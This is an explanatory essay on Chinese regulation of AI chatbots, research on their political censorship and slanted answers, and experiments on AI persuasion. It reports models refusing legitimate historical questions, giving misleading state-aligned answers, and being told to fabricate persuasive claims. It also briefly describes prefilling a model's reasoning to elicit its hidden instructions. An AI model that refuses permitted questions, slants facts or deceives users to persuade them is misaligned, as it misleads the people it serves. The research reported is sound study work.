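# Catherine Thorbecke on censorship and state control of Chinese AI chatbots

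## Thorbecke's columns and Beijing's rules for chatbots

Catherine Thorbecke, who earlier reported on technology for ABC News and CNN, writes a column on Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion. In August 2024 she wrote about the studio behind the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, which had censored feminist topics in livestreams of the game. She published *Made In China AI Is Getting More Persuasive* that December, and early in 2025 she wrote two columns on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, one arguing that a United States ban would not stop its models from spreading. Later columns covered Apple's troubles in China (June 2025), the crowded Chinese AI market (July 2025) and AI video (February 2026). In the autumn of 2026 she wrote about how Beijing sees the dangers of AI, in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (September) and *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (October). Outlets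 in Asia and the United States reprint her columns, so one piece can have several dates.

The chatbots in these columns run on large language models, which companies train on large amounts of text to produce text. Chinese law holds companies responsible for what their chatbots write, much as it holds websites responsible for what they publish. Nobody can read millions of chatbot answers in advance, the way a website's editors can read an article before publishing it, so the company has to build the control into the system.

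### Three points of control

A developer can do this at three points, starting with the training data. A model trained on no text about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square has little information to draw on when a user asks about them. Chinese industry analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out", according to Bit Wise's explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

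Once a model has learned to write, the developer trains it further on sample answers and on ratings by human annotators. If the annotators' instructions count criticism of the government as a fault, the model learns to avoid it. China has a standard for this work too. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety*. CSET notes that "safety" in the standard includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

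The last point is the application filter, software around the model that blocks questions or answers without changing the model. It uses lists of forbidden keywords and classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into categories. One reader of Bit Wise's explainer described DeepSeek's chatbot starting to answer a sensitive question and then deleting the whole reply. This would be expected if the model had an answer and the filter caught it late. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A downloaded copy doesn't include the company's filter, but it keeps any censorship that was trained into the model.

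These controls cause chatbots to refuse questions or give slanted answers. A chatbot refuses by declining to answer, changing the subject or deleting its answer. A slanted answer leaves out, distorts or replaces facts in favour of an official position. Filters mostly cause refusals, while training can cause either. Users can tell from a refusal that something is off limits, but they may not notice a slanted answer because it looks like any other.

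### The Interim Measures

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that registers public AI services and polices online content, issued them with six other government bodies. The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, was much harsher and would have required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which is impossible. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts how Chinese scholars published objections and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final text reflects many of their suggestions.

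AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), gives the rules in full. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, but not companies that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. They also apply to services from abroad. If one breaks the rules, the CAC is to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it under Article 20. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) notes that in practice China blocks Western chatbots.

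The central duty is in Article 4, which requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, the official Chinese list of political and social values. The same clause bars content that incites subversion or separatism, harms "the nation's image", undermines social stability or spreads false information, alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. It gives no test for any of these, so a provider has to guess when criticism of a policy becomes harm to the nation's image. Because the provider is responsible for the output, it has good reason to guess cautiously.

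The Measures are milder on training data. Articles 7 and 8 call for lawful sources, respect for copyright, consent for personal information, clear rules for annotators, and "effective measures" to raise the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, retrain the model to correct the fault, and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can also require providers to explain where the training data came from and how annotators labelled it.

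Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. That phrase is loose enough to cover most public chatbots. Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services filed with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. They read the faster pace as a sign that the CAC had come to trust the results of its company audits, which focused strongly on how models answered politically sensitive questions.

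### The tests before release

The Measures do not say how a company proves that its chatbot complies. A national standard that came into force on 1 November 2025 explains how. It developed from a technical document of February 2024 and a draft of May 2024, and DeepSeek, Baidu and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it. The full text, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), lists 31 risks. The first eight, classed as violations of core socialist values, repeat the list in Article 4 almost word for word. The rest cover nine kinds of discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

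Developers must prepare a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with 200 or more for each of the eight political risks, and update it every week. They also write banks of test questions and refresh those monthly. The main pass marks are these:

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random samples before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
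| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items of each type by hand; 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions in the last row, which a chatbot must not refuse, include ones about China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore cannot pass by blocking everything political. The chatbot has to discuss the Chinese system without harming the national image. This pushes developers away from refusals and towards slanted answers, at least on subjects where the official position differs from the historical record.

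In the third row, only the model's direct output counts, before any other software has processed it. On paper, then, a developer cannot use a filter to make a failing model pass and has to go back to training it.

How much of this happens in practice is less certain. The standard is only recommended and has no legal force of its own, and CSET's editors doubt that China can enforce its stricter parts while companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. Developers run the tests themselves, using single questions and answers, and nobody is required to try to trick the model. Bit Wise cites a Beijing tech worker's view that companies can use forbidden training data and hide it. But after companies submit their annotation rules, keyword list and test questions, the authorities get access to the model and run their own tests before release. Provincial offices of the CAC often ask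 for more than the standard does. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises clients to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent and to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000.

### Labels and artificial companions

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label what their systems generate with a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's metadata. Enforcement extends well beyond the chatbot companies. Late in 2025, Semafor reported that the authorities had removed nearly a million pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in three months. It also reported that some officials feared too much regulation would leave China second to the United States.

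The newest rules, which the CAC and four other bodies published in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They apply to chatbots that imitate a human personality to maintain an emotional relationship with the user, and they exempt customer service, question-answering, work assistants and teaching tools that don't do this. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, foster addiction in any user, or use emotional manipulation to push users into decisions against their own interests. They must remind users that they are talking to a machine. They must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

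The 2026 rules also impose political control, and they tighten it in one respect by applying the core socialist values directly to the training data, whereas the Interim Measures apply them to the service as a whole. The 2026 rules also ban "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undercut its own.

The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also shut a service down, and app stores must reject apps that have not completed their assessments. The two largest platforms, Alibaba and ByteDance, told users in early July that they would withdraw the customisable characters in their assistants, Qianwen and Doubao, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). People had used those characters for language practice and writing exercises as well as for company, so the firms seem to have removed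 more than the rules required. As for the regulators' motive, ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* repeats what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Wall Street Journal, that regulators worry chatbots "could take people out of the marriage market".

### Apple's delay and Beijing's fears

Thorbecke has written about how these controls affected a foreign company and about the fears of the officials behind them. Her June 2025 column, *Can Apple salvage the AI iPhone in China?*, came after Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, failed to launch there in May as earlier reports had suggested it would. She discussed the delay alongside regulatory hurdles and Apple's fading popularity with Chinese buyers, and argued that a partnership with Alibaba might still rescue the launch.

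A Chinese partner would help Apple comply with these rules. Apple Intelligence generates text and images for the public, so the Interim Measures apply to it in mainland China just as they do to a local chatbot. Alibaba already runs a public assistant under those rules and contributed to the standard, which has a section on models that run on the user's device, as part of Apple Intelligence does. Under this section, the provider should install a keyword filter on the device, keep safety logs and update the word list when the device is online. A phone maker that does this gives its Chinese customers a different product from the one it sells elsewhere. Still, Apple's case is weak evidence about censorship in particular, because the company also faced weak demand and a trade war at the time.

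Thorbecke addressed Beijing's motives in her September 2026 column, after a week in which American AI companies had warned that AI might destroy humanity. She wrote that Beijing's more immediate fear was that the technology "could help humans tear society apart first". Her evidence was a new essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. By her account, Chen put threats to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first and cyberattacks that harvest sensitive data second, and did not mention human extinction. She also described how a Californian security firm had used AI tools to build an attack that could take over a WeChat account in seconds, and how quickly WeChat's owner, Tencent, fixed the flaw. She argued that if researchers and companies can share such warnings across the Pacific, the American and Chinese governments can start with the dangers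 they both already see.

One essay by a spy chief is limited evidence for a claim about what Beijing fears. Chen's ministry is responsible for finding subversion and foreign interference, so he would probably rank them first in any year. Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, confirms that the essay appeared and describes it as a call for a "comprehensive security barrier". This fits Thorbecke's account but does not establish the order of priorities. The chatbot rules support her claim better. The technical document of February 2024 told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. Bit Wise found that the May 2024 draft standard dropped this passage. None of those dangers is among the 31 risks in the final version.

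Three weeks later, though, Thorbecke described a new Chinese policy document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether AI could exceed human control. Xi Jinping had meanwhile told Donald Trump that AI must stay under human control. So the September column is right about what Chinese regulators test for, but it is a less reliable guide to all the leadership's concerns.

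It also leaves out the content rules, and so misses an ambiguity in the phrase "social stability". As Thorbecke presents Chen's essay, the phrase refers to deepfakes and manipulation. In Article 4 it also covers what a chatbot may tell a citizen who asks about a protest. Singer and Sheehan suggest that the worry about chatbots' answers may have eased somewhat, because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a stray remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen does far less damage to the Party's control than a post that millions share. If they are right, the labelling rules address Chen's fears more directly than the refusal tests do, but developers still have to pass the refusal tests before releasing a chatbot.

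## How Chinese chatbots answer politically sensitive questions

Thorbecke's column on *Black Myth: Wukong*, printed in The Japan Times (2024) and the Taipei Times (2024) on 30 August 2024, is about a list of forbidden subjects that some streamers received with their copy of the game. The forbidden subjects were "feminist propaganda", COVID-19, China's game industry and anything that might start "negative discourse". Hero Games, an early backer of the studio, did not reply to Thorbecke's request for comment. Global Voices (2024) also reported the guidelines, from a leaked copy, and attributed them to the self-censorship a Chinese company needs to survive. Thorbecke argued that the ban had backfired by drawing attention to the studio's record of sexist remarks, and that silencing the subject was unwise for companies that want foreign customers.

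As with chatbots, a company set the limits here, and it gave no reasons. The streamers could at least read the list, whereas someone using a chatbot sees only the answer, so outsiders have to work out the limits by asking questions.

Journalists began testing Chinese chatbots with politically sensitive questions as soon as Baidu released Ernie Bot on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. AFP's reporters got state-approved answers to some taboo questions and no answer to others (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). The BBC's *Elusive Ernie* reported that the bot often met difficult questions with "Let's talk about something else." CNN also compared Ernie with GPT-4 that year, in a piece by Michelle Toh and Nectar Gan, not Thorbecke. In these early tests, Ernie refused some questions and gave slanted answers to others, but the tests were too small to show how often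 it did either.

### How often the models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and some in 2025, for *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations, although they managed fewer with Ernie Bot and could test it only in Chinese.

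They identified refusals by length and by stock phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". They called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct one, so an answer about the journalist Gao Yu had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. The table gives the results in Chinese, at the least random setting they used for each model:

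| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2% | 8.3% | 172 |
| DeepSeek | 36.5% | 22.6% | 265 |
| Ernie Bot | 31.7% | 17.7% | 180 |
| ChatGLM | 9.9% | 8.6% | 422 |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | 2.8% | not measured | 319 |
| GPT-4 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 377 |
| Llama 2 | 1.3% | not measured | 315 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6.2% | 513 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8.0% | 965 |

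The difference in refusals is very large, while the difference in errors is smaller and less regular. BaiChuan's low error rate may partly reflect how seldom it answered. Some of the errors were plainly political. One Chinese model wrote that there was no official information showing that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall. A third described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons, though this could also be an ordinary mistake by a model trained on very little text about him.

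The supplement to Pan and Xu's paper breaks the refusals down by subject. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, including the 1989 protests, followed by questions about Tibet and Xinjiang. The Chinese models seldom refused questions about leaders, policies or older historical events.

Most of these models are now long out of date. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in July 2026 on a different task, asking them in English to write social media posts supporting a claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for 96 percent of uncontroversial political claims but only 18 percent of accurate claims critical of China. The rate for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 88 to 24 percent, and Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China. But the rate for GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell only from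 99 to 92 percent. Chinese origin alone is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond.

### Deliberate control or training data

Pan and Xu argue that Chinese companies deliberately restrict these answers to comply with the rules. The main alternative explanation is that the models answer this way because they were trained on a censored internet. Decades of deletions have left little Chinese text about protests for any model to learn from.

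They first tested this by comparing languages. If Chinese text were the whole cause, a model should be much more open in English. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models. The comparison is flawed because the two versions of a question don't always match. The Chinese question about 1989 asks for the basic facts of the "June Fourth incident", while the English one asks about the "protests and massacre". The blunter wording could have triggered extra refusals in English and hidden part of the effect of language.

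They also compared answers to 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping and China's charity law. The gap in refusals shrank and most of the models gave answers of similar length, so weak technology or different commercial aims cannot explain the whole pattern. This is weaker evidence against training data as the explanation, because censorship would remove the most material on the most sensitive subjects.

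They also noted that ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least, but cautioned that this may be because it came out of a university setting. Later results for GLM 5.2 add to the doubt about whether the rules explain the difference. The same developer released that model long after the rules took effect, and it still wrote nearly all the critical posts.

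*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (Nature, 2026), makes the best case for the influence of training data. The researchers collected newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted, along with items from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, and looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They found it in 3.1 million Chinese documents, 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had reached the models' training material through other websites.

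American companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included this material.

To find out how such text affects a model, they gave Llama 2, an open-weight American model that had seen little Chinese, additional training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. The training also affected answers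 in English, though less, which is another reason to be cautious about Pan and Xu's comparison of languages.

The researchers then asked American chatbots political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 75 percent of the time. On subjects other than China, they chose the Chinese-language one about half the time, as expected by chance. When an AI model judged the answers of four commercial models, the figures ranged from 69 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88 percent for Claude Opus. The researchers could not compare these systems with versions trained without state media, so the link to training data remains an inference, though a well-supported one.

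The two studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Training on state newspapers can lead a model to praise the Party, but the newspapers contain no examples of an AI assistant declining to answer. GPT-4o could recite state media, yet it refused none of Pan and Xu's questions at the setting in the table. Propaganda in the training data is therefore a good explanation for a favourable tone, but it doesn't explain refusal rates of 30 to 60 percent well. Those refusals probably come from later training or from a filter. In China the two causes also overlap, because the rules require developers to screen their training data.

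### Slanted answers

For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen in 2025, using accounts set to New York. DeepSeek refused most often and most plainly. Ernie and Qwen wrote longer answers, some badly misleading. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation", and Ernie blamed the reports on "forces hostile against China". When the group asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, it gave two nearly identical answers that described China's judiciary as independent and did not name her.

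The group found almost no difference between answers in Chinese, English, French and Japanese. It is an advocacy organisation and published examples instead of rates, so this is weak evidence against the language effects that other researchers have measured. Its examples are still useful because Pan and Xu sent their questions through an API and could have missed some of what happens in the apps.

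Chinese chatbots can slant their answers even on subjects that aren't taboo. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation and received only praise. Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Colville supplied the first line of that reasoning, a sentence about recalling what it had been trained to say about China. The model continued with a list of instructions to itself, including to keep the answer positive and avoid "any negative or critical statements". When he replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the instructions were to use neutral language instead.

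This list is the model's continuation of Colville's opening line, not a leaked company document. The line presupposed that such instructions existed, and a language model will usually continue a text in the way that seems to fit. The result is interesting because the same opening produced a call for praise only for China, and not for the other three countries. Colville notes that the method is still being tested.

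Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 answers from nine open-weight models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese, and had two AI models judge whether each answer promoted the official account over the documented one. Across four generations of Qwen, the share that did rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and then 33.0 percent. Refusals fell from 9.0 to 5.4 and 2.0 percent, then rose to 4.6 percent.

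This would be expected if developers were responding to China's release tests, which limit how many ordinary political questions a chatbot may refuse, but the study can't confirm that because the four models also differ in size and design. Slant is also hard to judge. The three human experts who checked a sample often disagreed about it. Each AI judge caught fewer than half of the answers that most of the experts considered slanted, so the true rates are probably higher. Questions in Chinese produced more slant from every model, including the two from outside China, which fits the findings of Waight and colleagues.

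### One question: what happened on 4 June 1989?

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Won't Address Tiananmen. Here's What to Know* (2025) reports that soldiers shot and killed hundreds, possibly thousands, of demonstrators in Beijing. A Chinese chatbot can keep this from a user in three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

The application filter may delete the answer. The Loop's *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms* describes DeepSeek writing a balanced reply to a question about Taiwan. The reply then disappeared, and a stock message replaced it: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." Global Voices' *'Let's talk about something else'* (2025) reports the same message in response to a question about the 1989 protests, so a filter may well have been involved there too. Asking a downloaded copy is the way to check, because it has no company filter. The China Media Project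 (2025) cites the technology writer Kevin Xu, who pointed out that DeepSeek's V3 model does discuss Tiananmen when people run it on their own computers.

If the downloaded copy also refuses, the refusal comes from the model's training. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that an open-weight Qwen model refused 23 of 27 times when asked about 1989, including all nine times in English. A model can also combine the two kinds of control. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek V3 on Microsoft's servers with 10,030 prompts that another DeepSeek model had censored. V3 refused only 48 of them, most of which were about Tiananmen. It responded to another 1,296 with stock praise of China that didn't answer the question.

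Finally, a chatbot may give a slanted answer. Some of the models that Yang and colleagues tested described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue, near the square, as a military parade. Others may use the Party's names for the events, as an altered copy of the Qwen model did when it called them "the 1989 turmoil". In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answered the same kinds of question correctly. The model contained the information, but its training had made correct answers less likely, so ignorance does not fully explain the false ones.

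Users can easily notice when an answer disappears in front of them, but the reason for a refusal can be harder to see. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. A tourist would be more likely to suspect a technical fault than censorship. To notice a slanted answer, users have to know the facts or check them elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues used software that looked only for the wording of refusals, it found 73 percent of the refusals but under 5 percent of the slanted answers. None of these studies tested what users notice.

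### What the answers can't show about intent

Companies often have to guess what the rules forbid, so outsiders cannot tell whether a chatbot's refusal follows an order from Beijing or the company's own guess. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* explains that companies can be liable even for content they did not know was illegal, and that officials cannot publish a list of banned topics that includes the 1989 massacre without drawing attention to it.

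American models show similar patterns, although no Chinese regulator oversees them. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten commercial models, most of them American. On average, they refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism in countries that restrict speech and 14 percent in freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. Osmonbekov notes that neither this test nor the work of Waight and colleagues shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

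The rules and the high refusal rates together make it very likely that companies deliberately control Chinese models' answers. They don't show who chose a particular answer, or whether the aim was to persuade the user or to avoid trouble. The companies' keyword lists and their instructions to annotators would be much better evidence. Reporters Without Borders asked all three companies about their data and moderation. DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer these questions, and Alibaba replied that it was working to "build governance capabilities".

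## Whether Chinese AI could change what users believe

Thorbecke argued in *Made In China AI Is Getting More Persuasive* (NDTV, 6 December 2024) that AI can shift even firmly held beliefs, and that Chinese companies are among the leaders in persuasive technology, meaning products designed to change what users believe or do. Some of these companies already support Beijing's propaganda and military goals. Beijing could therefore use their tools to sway political opinion or sow division abroad, which she compared to Sun Tzu's idea of subduing an enemy without fighting.

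She added that the Chinese companies were following "playbooks developed by US Big Tech firms" for understanding users and keeping them engaged, so she treated persuasion as a product design problem everywhere. She named no Chinese chatbot in the column, though in 2025 she raised fears about the influence of DeepSeek's answers. She did not claim that Beijing had already changed anyone's mind with these tools.

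### Can a chatbot change a firmly held belief?

Thorbecke's evidence was an experiment published in Science that year. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into a statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model, which had been told to persuade participants and given their reasons, then argued against the theory for three rounds. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

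The original paper covered 2,190 believers in two studies. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study and 12.3 points more in the other. In both, the people who argued with the model lost about a fifth of their initial belief, and the effect had not faded two months later. Thorbecke correctly stressed that it worked even on people who considered the belief important to their identity, but the effect was weaker for them. Among those who gave their theory the highest importance rating, belief fell by only 5.8 points, barely more than the margin of error.

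The finding looks sound, even though Science attached an expression of concern to the paper in 2026. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the paper and the published analysis applied the screening criteria differently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In the corrected files that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, the sample in the main analyses drops to 2,044, but belief still falls by about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

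It is still quite different from propaganda, because the model was arguing against conspiracy theories and could draw on good evidence. Later experiments are closer to what Thorbecke feared. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate before national elections in three countries. The researchers compared people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival. Support from the chatbot raised the share who said they would vote for the candidate by 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland.

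*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was more persuasive than well-paid expert persuaders, including elite debaters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on opinions.

These results make Thorbecke's starting point stronger than when she wrote, but they come from experiments with people who had agreed to take part. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the voter study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects might not carry over to real politics. Outside a survey, people may not want to spend several minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

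### Facts matter more than personal data

According to Thorbecke, persuasive tools "rely heavily on analyzing personal data" and then tailor what they show each user. But in the largest experiment on chatbots, personalization added little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Giving the model information about the user, such as age, party and earlier views, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one.

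Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Canada, where the shift towards the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre fell from 7.2 to 2.5 points when the chatbot arguing for him had to avoid facts.

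According to the introduction to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, most scholars agree that personal targeting persuades. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. In any case, a chatbot can respond to whatever the user has just typed without a harvested profile, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the conspiracy theorists.

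Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to rely on information, and 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up, and it persuaded people about as well as before. This was a weak test of lying, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, if persuasion depends mostly on a steady supply of claims, a slanted model could persuade people with selected facts without knowing who they were.

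The same researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With this help, a small open-weight model moved opinion by about 9 points instead of about 6, matching a version of GPT-4o. Many governments and companies could achieve this kind of persuasion, so whether Chinese firms are in the lead matters less than Thorbecke's argument suggests. The result also supports her remark that policymakers will have to do more than cut off access to advanced chips.

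### The companies in the Australian report

For the Chinese side of her argument, Thorbecke relied on *Persuasive Technologies in China* (Zhang, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. The report defines persuasive technology as any digital system that shapes attitudes and behaviour by "exploiting physiological and cognitive reactions or vulnerabilities". This covers virtual-reality headsets and emotion sensors as well as generative AI. A chatbot that wins an argument with evidence fits the definition poorly, so the persuasion experiments and the ASPI report are largely about different things.

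The report's main examples are three companies. Midu sells generative AI tools that government and Party offices use to control public opinion. Suishi is developing a system that detects emotions in real time and works with a university laboratory in Tianjin whose research has national-security uses. Goertek makes wearables and virtual-reality devices, works on projects with the military and security services, and has developed equipment for training drone pilots.

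These links support Thorbecke's statement that some companies serve Beijing's propaganda and military goals. They are weaker evidence about persuasion abroad. Equipment for training drone pilots doesn't influence political beliefs, and Zhang and colleagues write only that Midu's tools "could also be used for foreign interference". *It's not too late to regulate persuasive technologies* (2024), an article in The Strategist by ASPI's own researchers, acknowledges that most of the case studies concern use inside China and offer "glimpses" of what might happen elsewhere.

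One exception is a newsletter from ASPI, which names three more companies, Silicon Intelligence, OneSight and Mobvoi, and lists disinformation campaigns aimed at foreign audiences among the ways companies have supported the Party. This is evidence that someone has used the tools abroad, which is more than Thorbecke needed for a claim about what Beijing could do. To show that the campaigns worked, researchers would have to find people who saw the material and measure a change in their views. ASPI returned to the subject a year later, in a report whose summary Schneier (2025) quotes in *Chinese Surveillance and AI*. Three of the summary's four topics are again about control at home, namely censorship of images, criminal justice and the policing of online information. The fourth is Chinese companies' AI platforms abroad.

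Thorbecke also repeated ASPI's description of China's commercial sector as "already a global leader" in persuasive technology. The report concentrates on Chinese companies, so it is a poor basis for ranking them against American ones. Her own point about American playbooks suggests that the Chinese companies learned much about this technology from their American rivals. She told her readers that the report had US State Department funding, which came from the Global Engagement Center, an office that worked against foreign propaganda. That funding is a reason to look for other evidence on how large the threat is, though it doesn't cast much doubt on who Midu's customers are.

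### Few experiments use Chinese models

Most of the persuasion research tests American systems. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Scientific American mentions DeepSeek among the more than 20 models in two related studies of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen for nine of the 13 model versions in their first study. However, they replaced Alibaba's conversational training with their own in seven of the nine, and they told every model which side of a British political issue to take. Their results show that Chinese models can persuade people, but not what happens when a Chinese model answers in its usual way.

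The closest test of this is *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which examined whether models' own political leanings influence American users. On immigration, the researchers compared two conservative-leaning models, including the Chinese GLM 5 Turbo, with two liberal-leaning ones. They concluded that the models do influence political attitudes. A slant could therefore plausibly affect users even when a model has not been instructed to persuade them, but Beijing does not require a particular answer on immigration or gun control.

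*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether Americans are less persuaded by a chatbot when they are told it is Chinese. Half of the 403 participants talked to "DiscoveryAI", described as American, and half to "ZhengheAI", described as Chinese. Both were GPT-4o, which argued against each person's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, and the label made no detectable difference.

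The participants trusted the intentions of the "Chinese" model less before they began, but this did not protect them. Everyone talked to a persuasive chatbot, so some of the overall shift may have happened without one, although that wouldn't affect the comparison between the labels. A bigger limitation is that neither topic was about China. People may be more suspicious when a Chinese chatbot defends the Chinese government.

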